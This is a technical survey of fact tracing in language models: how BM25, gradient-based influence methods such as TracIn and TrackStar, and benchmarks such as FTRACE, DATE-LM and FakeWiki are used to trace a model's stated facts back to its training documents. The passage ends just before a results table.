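# Tracing factual recall in language models to pretraining documents

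## What does it mean to trace a fact to training documents?

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training documents that account for a fact a language model states. For example, a model might complete the sentence "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", and someone may want to know where that answer came from. Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Suppose the whole training corpus consisted of five one-sentence documents.

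| Document | Text | Relation to the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Biography | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867. | States it |
| City guide | Warsaw is the birthplace of Marie Curie. | States it |
| Quiz card | Marie Curie was born in what is now the capital of Poland. | Implies it |
| Prize list | Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. | Mentions only the subject |
| Recipe | Whisk the flour slowly into the batter. | None |

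"Where did the answer come from?" has at least three readings, and they can pick out different documents.

**Which documents state the fact?** A supporting document, on this reading, is one whose text states or entails the fact. The biography and the city guide state it. The quiz card is a harder case because it supports the fact only for a reader who knows that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. This reading concerns only the texts, so the answer would be the same if no model had been trained on them.

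**Which documents influenced the model's answer?** This question is about the effect each document had during training. The biography presumably made "Warsaw" more probable. The prize list may have done the same, if training on it changed how the model processes the name Marie Curie. The city guide may have had very little effect if it appeared late in training, after the model had learned the fact.

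To test whether a model's answer depends on a document, one would remove the document, retrain the model and check the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.80 after training on all five documents, 0.78 without the biography, 0.77 without the city guide and 0.15 without either. The answer then depends on at least one of the two documents being present, but it doesn't matter much which one. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) similarly notes that deleting one of several copies is likely to have no effect, even though the copies are influential together.

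Influence is the change in a model's answer that comes from adding, removing or reweighting a training document, so it covers both documents that changed the answer and documents the model needed to produce it. Confusingly, the literature uses "attribution" for both support and influence. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, trace the two uses to different research communities. Researchers in natural language processing mostly mean a source that corroborates a claim, whether or not it is in the training data, while researchers in machine learning mean training data that contributed to the output. Below, "attribution method" means a procedure that scores training documents by their estimated influence.

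The name "fact tracing" comes from *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022), which defines the task as identifying which training examples taught a model to generate a particular factual assertion. This definition is causal, but the paper grades methods on whether they retrieve examples that express the fact, which measures support rather than causation. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a later attribution method, has the same mismatch. It describes the examples that "cause" a model to generate a fact, but tests for abstracts that express it.

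The mismatch does no harm if the documents that state a fact are also the ones that influenced the model's answer. Akyürek and colleagues had some reason to expect this, because they fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on sentences stating facts it had failed to produce before. The assumption is much less safe for an ordinary pretraining corpus. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found that plain word search was better at finding passages that entail a fact, while their attribution method was better at finding passages that raise the probability of the answer. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) defines its task purely in terms of support, as ranking the documents that best support a given response.

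### Pretraining and factual recall

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training. The training program cuts a large body of text, the pretraining corpus, into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. Some older models, such as BERT, instead learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence. Tracing is a research problem because neither procedure stores triples or records which documents the model learned a fact from.

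Factual recall means that a model produces a correct fact from its weights, without a document in the prompt. The usual test is a fill-in-the-blank prompt, or cloze. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned subject-relation-object triples into sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" and counted a model as knowing the fact if it could predict the missing object. They scored it by how high it ranked the right word among about 21,000 candidates. The blank has to come last for models that process text only from left to right, so Chang and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:".

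Such a test does not sharply separate the facts a model knows from those it doesn't. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation by hand and saw that other wordings gave better or worse results, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. Akyürek and colleagues ask whether a model knows a fact if it gives the right assertion a probability of 10%. They adopted the convention that a model had learned a fact in fine-tuning if the answer was missing from its top three guesses beforehand and came first afterwards.

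### Searching for the words: BM25

The simplest way to look for documents that state a fact is to search for its words. BM25, a standard formula for this, grew out of work on search systems in the 1980s and 1990s. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) explain the theory behind it in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*. BM25 adds points to a document's score for each query word the document contains, with more points for words that occur in fewer documents of the corpus. Repeating a word adds points too, but each repetition adds less than the one before. A match counts for less in a long document than in a short one, because a long document is more likely to contain a given word by chance. The score does not depend on word order or on the language model.

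For the query "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", BM25 ranks the biography first because it contains all six words. The quiz card contains five and comes second, ahead of the city guide, which contains only "Warsaw", "Marie" and "Curie". BM25 therefore ranks a document that only implies the fact above one that states it. This happens partly because the toy corpus is so small that "was" and "Warsaw" each occur in two documents and carry equal weight. Among millions of documents, "was" and "in" would have almost no weight and "Warsaw" would have much more, so the city guide would probably overtake the quiz card. A document that stated the fact without using either name would still score close to zero.

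### Estimating influence from gradients

Estimating how a document affected the model requires looking at the model's weights. Let $\theta$ be the weights, and let the query $q$ be the prompt "Marie Curie was born in" with the answer "Warsaw". The loss $L(q)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer, so it is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The gradient $\nabla L(q)$ has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases.

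A training step on a document $d$ moves the weights a small distance against the gradient of the document's own loss. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the distance:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L(d)$$

When the step is small, the loss on the query changes by roughly its gradient times the movement of the weights. Substituting the movement gives the basic influence formula:

$$L(q,\theta') - L(q,\theta) \approx \nabla L(q)\cdot(\theta'-\theta) = -\eta\, \nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(d)$$

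The dot product multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the products. If the sum is positive, the step that improved the model's prediction of $d$ also made "Warsaw" more probable.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.01, and the query's gradient is $(-2, 1)$. If the biography's gradient is $(-3, 1)$, the dot product is $6 + 1 = 7$, and a training step on the biography lowers the loss on the query by about 0.07. A probability of 0.40 for "Warsaw" would rise to about 0.43. If the recipe's gradient is $(1, 2)$, the dot product is $-2 + 2 = 0$, and a step on the recipe leaves the probability at 0.40.

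Garima and colleagues built a method called TracIn on this formula. They call a training example a proponent if it lowers the loss on the query and an opponent if it raises it. A document's influence over a whole training run is the sum of $\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(d)$ over every step that used the document. If each step uses one document and the exact changes in loss replace these approximations, the influences of all the documents sum to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

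The approximation is accurate where it can be checked. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, with 240,000 weights, the estimated changes in loss at single steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. Nobody keeps the weights from every training step of a large model, so the practical version of TracIn uses a handful of saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that this shortcut may make the estimates less accurate.

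TracIn is an account of what moved the answer. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from what the model needed, and ask how a prediction would change if a training example had not been there. Since retraining once for every example costs far too much, they work out how the final weights would shift if the example counted for slightly more in training. The resulting effect on the query's loss is

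$$I(d,q) = -\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(d)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The Hessian measures how much the loss on the rest of the training data would rise if the weights moved in a given direction, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points. Multiplying by its inverse therefore shrinks the estimate for a document whose gradient points in a direction of strong resistance, and enlarges it where there is little.

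A negative $I$ means that giving $d$ more weight would make "Warsaw" more probable. Some papers, including *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), drop the minus sign so that proponents get high scores. Removing one of $n$ documents changes its weight by $-1/n$, so the predicted change in the query's loss is $-I/n$. Koh and Liang tested this on a simple digit classifier by removing training images one at a time and retraining. The predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 images with the largest estimated influence.

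The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, and neither condition holds for large neural networks such as language models. The Hessian for a model with 8 billion weights would also have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so every method in use at that scale approximates it to reduce computation. Even a perfect estimate would only measure the effect of removing one document at a time. It would correctly rate the biography and the city guide as nearly dispensable individually, but it would not show that removing both matters much more.

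### Scoring a ranked list

BM25 and the attribution methods each rank the training documents for every query. Researchers mostly compare these rankings using two measures borrowed from the study of search engines.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all queries, of one divided by the rank of the first supporting document. If that document is at rank 1 for one query and rank 4 for another, and the method finds none for a third, the MRR is $(1 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.42$. Documents ranked below the first supporting one do not affect the score, so a method that ranked the biography first and the city guide last would still score 1 on the Curie query.

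Recall@10 measures how well the top ten results recover the supporting documents. ("Recall" here is a search term, unrelated to factual recall.) Papers define it very differently. Chang and colleagues count the share of queries with at least one supporting document in the top ten, which gives $2/3$, or 0.67, for the three queries above. Akyürek and colleagues must be counting the share of supporting examples found, at least on their synthetic data, because TracIn reached a perfect MRR there (100 on their percentage scale) but a recall@10 of only 8. If recall had meant "at least one hit", it would also have been 100. Each query in that data had 62 labelled supporting examples on average, too many to fit in the top ten. Yu and colleagues avoid this limit by cutting the list at $N$, the number of documents that support the fact, so a perfect ranking always scores 1. Recall figures from these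 papers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

Both measures count supporting documents as the correct results, so a method would score lower for ranking the prize list first, even if it did so because training on that list had affected the model's answer.

### Why anyone wants this, and what it takes

One use of tracing is to check a model's claims. Li and colleagues consider an auditor who needs to know whether a claim is correct and which source most likely supports it. A supporting document does not make the claim true, but the auditor can judge the document.

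Worledge and colleagues point out that an outside source refuting a wrong answer does little to explain why the model gave it, so it is of limited help in fixing the model. Influence alone is not enough either, because attribution methods can flag training documents unrelated to the content of the answer. Someone looking for the origin of a false claim needs documents that both influenced the model and state the claim. Sometimes the search shows that the answer was not an error. Chang and colleagues' model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, while the answer key listed Australia, and the top-ranked training passage described the Victoria Park in London.

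A developer who removes training data to stop a model from repeating a piece of information has to find a set of documents whose absence would change the model's answer. Deleting only the most influential document may have no effect if others contain the same information.

All of these methods require access to the training corpus, and BM25 requires only that. Gradient methods also use the model's weights, and the full form of TracIn uses checkpoints saved during training. Directly testing which documents the model needed means retraining it. Chang and colleagues had both the corpus and the weights because they pretrained their own models, the largest with 8 billion weights, on a public collection of web text with 365 million passages. They compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the resulting index still took up 87 terabytes. An outsider who can only send prompts to a model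 can measure its factual recall but can't trace its answers to training documents.

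## How are fact-tracing benchmarks built?

To score a ranked list of documents, researchers need to know which documents are correct, but ordinary pretraining corpora don't come with these labels. Some benchmark builders choose or write documents and train a model on them, so they know which training documents contain each fact. Others take an existing corpus and label the documents that state a fact. Either way, the labels mostly record whether a document supports a fact, not whether it influenced the model.

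### Real facts taught by fine-tuning

When Akyürek and colleagues introduced fact tracing, they built the benchmark FTRACE-TREX by combining two existing resources. T-REx is a collection of Wikipedia abstracts (the opening passages of articles), annotated with the fact triples each sentence expresses and where the subject and object appear. LAMA is a set of cloze prompts that Petroni and colleagues made from triples. Because the two resources share their triples, a program can match each prompt to the sentences that express its fact without anyone having to read them.

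Suppose the biography from the toy corpus, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867", were a T-REx sentence. Hiding the object gives the training example "Marie Curie was born in ___ on 7 November 1867", with the answer "Warsaw". Hiding the subject gives "___ was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867", with the answer "Marie Curie". The benchmark labels both examples as proponents, meaning that they support the fact, regardless of their effect on the model. The query is the LAMA prompt "Marie Curie was born in ___".

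Many sentences express several facts. If an example masks Curie's date of birth, it still shows "Warsaw" and so supports the fact about her birthplace. Akyürek and colleagues therefore rank whole sentences, giving each the highest score among its masked versions.

The resulting benchmark has about 448,000 sentences, 1.56 million masked examples and 31,479 queries, although the caption of the paper's table gives 1 million examples and 27,000 queries. A query has 83 labelled examples on average, counting each masking separately.

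Akyürek and colleagues then fine-tuned mT5-base, a multilingual model with 580 million weights, on the masked examples. Its pretraining corpus included all of Wikipedia, so the model had probably already trained on most of these sentences. The right answer was among its top three guesses for 24.3% of the queries before fine-tuning and 47.4% afterwards.

When a model already predicts an answer with confidence, that answer produces almost no gradient, a problem known as saturation. The main evaluation therefore uses three random samples of 200 queries, limited to facts that mT5 learned during fine-tuning under the top-three convention. The training set still contains sentences about facts that mT5 knew before fine-tuning, because the filter applies only to the queries.

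The filter is imperfect, as Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge. It counts an answer ranked fourth before fine-tuning as unknown, although most of the learning happened in pretraining and fine-tuning only had to raise the answer's rank slightly. The filter also skews the sample towards rarely stated facts. Queries that mT5 learned during pretraining had about 2.5 times as many labelled examples as those it learned in fine-tuning, presumably because models learn frequently stated facts first.

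The T-REx annotations are semi-automatic, and some are loose. One sentence labelled as stating "Mishal Husain works for the BBC" is about a BBC spelling contest in which Husain took over as word pronouncer. Another, labelled as stating "Kenneth Leighton plays the piano", describes a prize-winning piano piece that Leighton composed. Both sentences name the subject and the object, but a strict reader would not say that either one states the fact.

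The annotations are also incomplete. T-REx mostly records literal statements, so "Obama was born in Honolulu" would not count as support for the fact that he was born in Hawaii, even if the model had inferred the state from the city. An attribution method that correctly found the Honolulu sentence would lose points for it.

### Why the candidate pool gives an upper bound

Scoring a few hundred candidates with gradients took about 15 minutes per query, so scoring 1.56 million was out of the question. For each query, Akyürek and colleagues instead assembled a pool from four sources:

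- every labelled supporting example
- the top 100 results from BM25
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 random examples from the whole set

The BM25 results are distractors that share many words with the query. The examples with the same answer are included because attribution methods tended to retrieve any example with that answer, whether or not it stated the fact.

The pool contains all the supporting examples but leaves out most of the others. This can move the first supporting example up the ranking but never down. Suppose it ranks second in the pool, for a reciprocal rank of 0.5, but eight examples outside the pool would have scored higher. Its rank in the full set is then 10, and its reciprocal rank is 0.1. MRR and recall@10 in the pool are therefore upper bounds on their values in the full set.

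The pool barely raises BM25's scores, because it includes all of BM25's top 100 results. Akyürek and colleagues call these scores exact, though they could be slightly too high where the first supporting example falls outside the top 100. In those cases, the error in reciprocal rank is less than 0.01.

This makes the comparison valid in only one direction. A method with a lower MRR than BM25 in the pool would also have a lower MRR in the full set, but a method that beats BM25 in the pool might score lower than BM25 in the full set. Results in the pool and the full set can differ greatly. When Chang and colleagues later tested TRAK, it did moderately well against 300 distractors per query but found almost nothing among 19.6 million sentences.

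### Invented entities

FTRACE-TREX could put attribution methods at a disadvantage because mT5 may already have learned the facts, and because the prompts share a lot of wording with the sentences, which helps BM25. Akyürek and colleagues built FTRACE-SYNTH to remove the first problem and reduce the second.

One synthetic benchmark has 5,000 invented entities, each with a number and four names. The fourth entity, for example, appears as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV". The 37 relations come from the T-REx dataset, and each has two phrasings, such as "was born in" and "birth place is". A program links entities by relations at random, so the facts need not make sense. In one query, the model has to complete "entity-3300 was written in ___" with "entity-CMXCVII".

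There are 50,000 such facts. Each training example expresses two of them, and different pairings and maskings produce 3.19 million examples. Akyürek and colleagues use 5,000 facts as queries, each in two surface forms. mT5 answered none of them correctly before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards. Since the links are random, the model can't have inferred one fact from another, and the labels don't miss any examples that only imply the answer.

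The design guarantees that the model learned each fact from its labelled examples as a group (62 on average), but it doesn't show which examples mattered. If the first 20 were enough to teach the fact, the other 42 had little effect, yet the labels treat them all the same. The text is also unlike a normal corpus. To connect a query with some of its supporting examples, a model has to learn that "3300" and "MMMCCC" name the same thing, which has little to do with how it learns a fact such as where Marie Curie was born.

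### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, dropped both the fine-tuning and the candidate pool. They tested facts that their models could have learned from pretraining on C4 web text.

Chang and colleagues took their facts from a cleaned version of T-REx. After removing prompts with several correct answers, they had 1.2 million triples covering 97 relation types, and they wrote a prompt template for each type by hand. They drew 5,415 test queries from these triples. They balanced the sample between rare and common facts, reduced the share of frequent answers such as "USA" and "English", and limited the number of facts that all their models got wrong.

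The test set is therefore much easier than the pool it came from. The 8-billion-weight model correctly completes 32.4% of all the prompts but about 71% of the test queries, failing on 1,592 of 5,415. Each query includes the correct answer even if the model would have given another one, so in those 1,592 cases the main evaluation traces a fact that the model does not recall.

In the first of two evaluations, each method searches 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. The T-REx annotations again serve as labels, with an average of 2.5 supporting sentences per fact. The Wikipedia sentences are a stand-in for the model's actual training data, C4, which may express the same facts in quite different words.

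The second evaluation uses the real training data, and the candidates are all 365 million passages of C4. Nobody has annotated these passages with triples, so Chang and colleagues had an entailment model judge the ones that each method retrieved. An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another. Theirs was a version of T5 with 11 billion weights, which they applied in four steps:

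1. Split the passage into sentences.
2. Slide a window of three sentences along it, and score how strongly each window entails the fact.
3. Take the highest of these scores as the score of the passage.
4. Count the passage as supporting the fact if the score is at least 0.5.

This also helps to explain why their recall@10 requires only one hit per query. They can compute it by labeling only the top ten passages, whereas measuring the share of all supporting passages that a method found would require labels for the entire corpus.

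Chang and colleagues checked 100 passages with each label by hand, without seeing the labels, and found 13% false positives and 11% false negatives. In just over half of the errors, the passage implied the fact without strictly entailing it. Those error rates are tolerable for comparing methods whose scores differ widely, but a single false positive in the top ten can make a miss count as a hit.

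Some errors come from the answer key. For one T-REx prompt, the task is to name the country where "City" is located, and the expected answer is Finland. The model answered "United States", and the entailment model classified a passage about the town of Many, Louisiana, as support for that answer. The passage begins "Many city is located in Louisiana State". In other cases, as with Victoria Park, the model's answer is also true. Chang and colleagues traced the model's supposedly wrong answers and found an entailing passage among the top ten for 28.5% of them. Many of those answers were correct alternatives.

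### Planting false facts

A weakness of all the T-REx benchmarks is that a method can do well by matching words, since a sentence that states a fact usually contains the same names as the query. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *DATE-LM* by planting falsehoods. DATE-LM is a broader benchmark that also tests attribution methods on selecting training data and filtering toxic examples. Its factual task uses short prompts from ROME, earlier work on editing facts inside language models.

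Jiao and colleagues picked 20 answers, such as "Microsoft", "piano" and "Rome", and collected the prompts to which each was the right answer. They held out a tenth of these prompts. They replaced the answer in half of the rest with a wrong one of the same general kind, changing Microsoft to Google, for example, and piano to guitar. They added 3,000 unrelated facts, which brought the training set to 5,473 examples, and fine-tuned several models on it.

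They then ran each model five times on the held-out prompts and kept the prompts where it gave the planted wrong answer every time. In one training example, Canada replaces Italy as the country where the cheese caciocavallo was created. The model then completes the held-out prompt "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada" instead of "Italy". (The paper's list of swaps shows the reverse, with Canada changed to Italy.) The correct result for the Ferrero query is the set of training examples with the same swap.

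This makes the labels very different from those of the other benchmarks. The cheese example neither states nor implies anything about Ferrero. Its link to the query is a planted error that the model has extended to a new case. DATE-LM therefore tests whether a method can find the origin of a wrong pattern. This is useful, and arguably closer to testing influence than FTRACE-TREX is, but a perfect score would not show that a method could find the document stating a particular fact.

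The test is also small. The training set contains 2,473 examples for the 20 answers, so the held-out tenth must be about 275 prompts. Pythia-1B gave the planted answer least often, on 9.1% of them, which leaves around 25 queries. Llama 3.1 8B gave it on 43.6%, or around 120. Because each model has its own query set, scores are hard to compare between models. But the training set is small enough for Jiao and colleagues to test influence directly by deleting the top-ranked examples and fine-tuning again, which would take too much compute on C4.

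### Fabricated articles and decoys

FakeWiki, the benchmark in DataDignity, presents invented facts in ordinary encyclopedic prose. Li and colleagues prompted three language models to write articles of up to 500 words about people, places, events and concepts that do not exist. They removed near-duplicates and any article whose title a language model judged to refer to something real, which left 3,537 articles. For each article, they generated five questions of at most 20 words, with answers of at most five words.

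They also generated three kinds of variant from each article. If the Curie biography were a FakeWiki article and the question were where she was born, the variants might look like this:

| Variant | Example | Counts as correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Warsaw was the birthplace, in 1867, of Marie Curie. | Yes |
| Retro-generated document | An article about bridges, with an allusion to Warsaw in a footnote | Yes |
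| Anti-document | Marie Curie was born on 7 November 1867. | No |

The most useful idea here is the anti-document, a version of the original document that keeps the name, the topic and most of the wording but removes the facts that answer the questions. A method that only recognises the topic should rank the two about equally high.

Li and colleagues continued pretraining nine already trained models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and their variants. The models were trained to predict the next token in plain text, as in normal pretraining, and the training text included none of the questions. Li and colleagues then asked each question directly and in four disguised forms: with unrelated words substituted for many of the content words, inside a role-play, after irrelevant filler, or as an indirect hint. A method succeeds if it ranks the original article or any valid variant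 in its top ten.

The labels depend on language models having followed their instructions, and Li and colleagues do not report checking them by hand. For the retro-generated documents, they instructed the model to hide the meaning of each answer in an unrelated article, as a pun or an acrostic if necessary, and never to mention the question. A document could meet these requirements by alluding to Warsaw without connecting it to Marie Curie, but it would not support the fact in any normal sense. The problem is probably limited, since a method can also succeed by finding the original or a paraphrase.

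Some anti-documents may be mislabeled. The instructions allowed the model that wrote them to change facts as well as delete them, so an anti-document might give Curie a different birthplace. The anti-documents also appear to have been part of the target models' training text. If a target model repeated the altered birthplace, the anti-document would be the most likely source, but it would be labeled as the wrong source. The labels depend on which article a question came from, and Li and colleagues describe no step that removes wrong responses.

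Recall@10 is also a lenient measure for this design. Unless an article has many anti-documents, a method that matches documents only by topic could return them all in the top ten along with the original and still succeed. Checking whether the original ranks first is a harder test.

### How the designs compare

| Benchmark | Facts | How the model learned them | Words shared by query and document | Documents that only imply the fact |
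|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTRACE-TREX | Real | Fine-tuning, after pretraining on Wikipedia | Many | Mostly unlabelled, so they count as wrong |
| FTRACE-SYNTH | Invented | Fine-tuning | Fewer, because names and phrasings vary | Cannot occur |
| T-REx and C4 searches | Real | Pretraining | Many | Mostly unlabelled in T-REx; in C4 an entailment model decides |
| DATE-LM | False versions of real facts | Fine-tuning | Few apart from the planted answer | Correct results share the error, not the queried fact |
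| FakeWiki | Invented | Continued pretraining | Names occur in both sources and decoys | Hidden allusions count as correct |

Invented facts give the best evidence of where a model learned something. With real facts, the model may have learned the answer from an unlabelled document or guessed it. FakeWiki doesn't fully rule out guessing, because its filter was applied only to titles, and some answers about a fictional place or event may be easy to guess.

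The training stage matters because attribution methods depend on what the model still had to learn. A few thousand examples repeated over several passes are much easier to trace than one passage among 365 million, so success on DATE-LM or FakeWiki is weak evidence that a method would work on a full pretraining corpus. Only the C4 search tests this directly, and its labels are the least certain.

Researchers disagree most about word overlap. Jiao and colleagues regard it as a bias in FTRACE-TREX that makes simple search look better than it is. That objection is fair if the benchmark is meant to test whether a method detects influence. But web pages that state where someone was born usually name the person and the place, so the shared words are legitimate evidence for someone trying to find those pages. A benchmark that removes them is harder than the real task.

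No design deals well with documents that only imply a fact. The quiz card in the toy corpus, which gives Curie's birthplace as "what is now the capital of Poland", would probably count as wrong in FTRACE-TREX and could count as right or wrong in C4. Chang and colleagues give a harder case, a prompt about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema. The passage their attribution method ranked first mentions that he was born in Amsterdam. This does not entail that he spoke Dutch, so the passage counts as a miss, although it could plausibly have led the model to answer "Dutch".

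## How well do attribution methods find documents that state a fact?

In the main comparisons, BM25 has found supporting documents for real facts more reliably than gradient-based attribution methods. These comparisons range from a few hundred candidates to 365 million. Attribution methods have done better on invented or falsified facts, where the query shares few words with the correct documents. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which ranges from 0 to 1, for the best method of each kind.

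| Benchmark | Candidates per query | BM25 | Embedding similarity | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTRACE-TREX | A few hundred | 0.776 | 0.643 | 0.624 |
| FTRACE-SYNTH | A few hundred | 0.877 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| DATE-LM, planted falsehoods | 5,473 | 0.826 | 0.965 | 0.991 |
| DATE-LM, rerun of FTRACE | 6,708 | 0.850 | 0.500 | 0.465 |
| T-REx | 19.6 million | 0.592 | 0.620 | 0.365 |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.687 | 0.636 | 0.338 |

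An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that similar texts get similar lists. For T-REx and C4, the embeddings come from Gecko, a separate model built for text search. For the other benchmarks, they come from the hidden states of the model under study, which are the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. Both DATE-LM rows are for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Results on small pools

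Akyürek and colleagues published the first of these scores in 2022. They tuned TracIn and the hidden-state method, choosing the best layers for each, but used BM25 without tuning. BM25 still reached an MRR of 77.6 out of 100 on FTRACE-TREX. Combining the two tuned methods by adding their scores gave 67.7, better than either alone. A crude baseline that favoured every example with the right answer scored 14.5, so the tuned methods did more than match the answer.

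BM25's advantage was in ranking a supporting sentence at the very top. Its recall@10 was 60.9, below the best combination's 61.7, although the paper's text describes BM25 as ahead on both MRR and recall@10. The MRR result is more reliable because BM25's lead would be at least as large in the full set.

TracIn also did better with checkpoints from mT5's pretraining (62.4) than from its fine-tuning (48.6). The queries were facts that mT5 had supposedly learned during fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning checkpoints should have been more useful if TracIn had been detecting where the model learned them.

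On the invented facts of FTRACE-SYNTH, the order reversed, with TracIn scoring 100, hidden states 99.6 and BM25 87.7. Of TracIn's top ten examples, 99.5% supported the fact, compared with 52% of BM25's. But TracIn's score is an upper bound, and could be lower if it ranked all 3.19 million examples.

### What happens when the pool grows

*TRAK* introduced a method that approximates a neural network with a simpler model, whose dependence on its training data is much easier to calculate. The paper tested the method on FTRACE-TREX, using a 300-million-parameter mT5 model. Chang and colleagues later reimplemented it and obtained an MRR of 0.401 with about 300 distractors per query, which they describe as similar to the original paper's result. When they searched all 19.6 million T-REx sentences, the MRR was 0.001.

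A moderate score can fall this far simply because there are more distractors. Suppose a method ranks 1% of the distractors above the best supporting sentence. With 300 distractors, three rank above it, so the reciprocal rank is 1/4. With 19.6 million, 196,000 rank above it, and the reciprocal rank is about 0.000005. To reach even 0.1 on the full set, the method can rank at most nine distractors above the supporting sentence.

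This overstates the problem slightly, because researchers deliberately fill small pools with difficult distractors. Chang and colleagues also blame most of TRAK's failure on specific design choices. But tests on the small pool had revealed little of those weaknesses, and the 2022 scores should be read with that in mind.

### How TrackStar works

Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar to search a whole pretraining corpus by gradient. It turns every training passage and every query into a vector, then compares the vectors:

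1. Compute the loss gradient. For a query, the loss covers only the tokens of the answer. For a training passage, it covers every token.
2. Divide each entry by $\sqrt{V}$, where $V$ is an estimate of the average squared gradient for that weight. The optimizer, the routine that updates the weights during training, already keeps this estimate (its "second moment"). Some weights have large gradients on almost any text, and the division stops them from dominating the score.
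3. Multiply the result by a random matrix $P$, which reduces it to 65,536 numbers. This approximately preserves the dot products between gradients.
4. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is an approximation of the Hessian.
5. Divide the vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1.
6. Take the dot product of the passage's vector and the query's vector. This is the passage's score.

Written as a formula, with $G$ for the vector after step 4, the score of a document $d$ for a query $q$ is

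$$G(z) = R^{-1/2} P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(d,q) = \frac{G(d)}{\lVert G(d)\rVert}\cdot\frac{G(q)}{\lVert G(q)\rVert}$$

Both vectors contain a factor of $R^{-1/2}$, so their product contains $R^{-1}$, which corresponds to the inverse Hessian in Koh and Liang's formula.

The new part of the method is how it estimates $R$. Earlier methods had used a matrix $R_{\text{train}}$, which records the directions that are common among the gradients of the training examples. Chang and colleagues found that this still favoured passages resembling the prompt template, such as "is located in the following country". They therefore computed a matrix $R_{\text{eval}}$ in the same way from the gradients of the test queries, and mixed the two:

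$$R = \lambda R_{\text{eval}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{train}}$$

Multiplying by $R^{-1/2}$ shrinks the directions that all the queries share, leaving more of what is specific to each fact. This step needs a set of similar queries, so TrackStar is less suited to tracing a single answer. The value of $\lambda$ is 0.90 for T-REx and 0.99 for C4, where the training gradients are larger because the passages are longer.

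The division in step 5 matters because long passages tend to have large gradients. In the earlier example with two weights, the query's gradient was $(-2, 1)$ and the biography's was $(-3, 1)$, for a dot product of 7. If a long, irrelevant catalogue page has the gradient $(-10, -8)$, its dot product with the query's gradient is $20 - 8 = 12$, so it outranks the biography. Dividing each dot product by the lengths of its two gradients gives the biography a score of 0.99 and the catalogue page 0.42.

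Without the random projection, the 87-terabyte index would be about 120,000 times larger, which is too large to store. The projection does not depend on the query, so Chang and colleagues had to process each passage only once and could reuse its vector for every search. At the vector length they used, the gains from longer vectors had nearly stopped for the smaller models but not for the 8-billion-weight model, so TrackStar's scores might improve with more storage.

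### TrackStar against word search

On the 19.6 million T-REx sentences, TrackStar had an MRR of 0.365, compared with 0.592 for BM25 and 0.620 for Gecko. It ranked a supporting sentence in the top ten for 49.6% of queries, versus 77.3% for BM25 and 79.4% for Gecko.

The results on C4 were similar. TrackStar's MRR was 0.338, while BM25 reached 0.687 and Gecko 0.636. BM25 scored higher than on T-REx despite searching almost 19 times as many candidates. This may be because, for many facts, a web corpus contains more supporting passages than a set of Wikipedia abstracts does. The labelling methods also differ, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

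TrackStar's result is still impressive for a gradient method. For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of its top ten passages out of 365 million supported the fact, even though the method never compares the words of the query and the passage. Its MRR also rose with the size of the model and the amount of training. But someone who only wants to find documents that state a fact would do better with BM25, which finds one in the top ten for 84.5% of queries and needs no gradients. The reason to use TrackStar is that it does better at a different task, finding passages that change the model's answer.

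### Where attribution methods beat BM25

The main opposing evidence comes from DATE-LM, where Jiao and colleagues planted false answers in the fine-tuning data and tested how well five gradient methods found the examples responsible for a model's error. Two are the dot product of gradients and their cosine, which is the dot product divided by the gradients' lengths. LESS also uses the cosine but first adjusts the gradients for the optimizer. DataInf and EK-FAC approximate the Hessian, and required too much compute to run on the 8-billion-weight model.

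The table shows each method's MRR and the results of a retraining check. For the check, Jiao and colleagues removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each planted answer, fine-tuned the model again, and measured how often it still gave the planted answer (lower is better).

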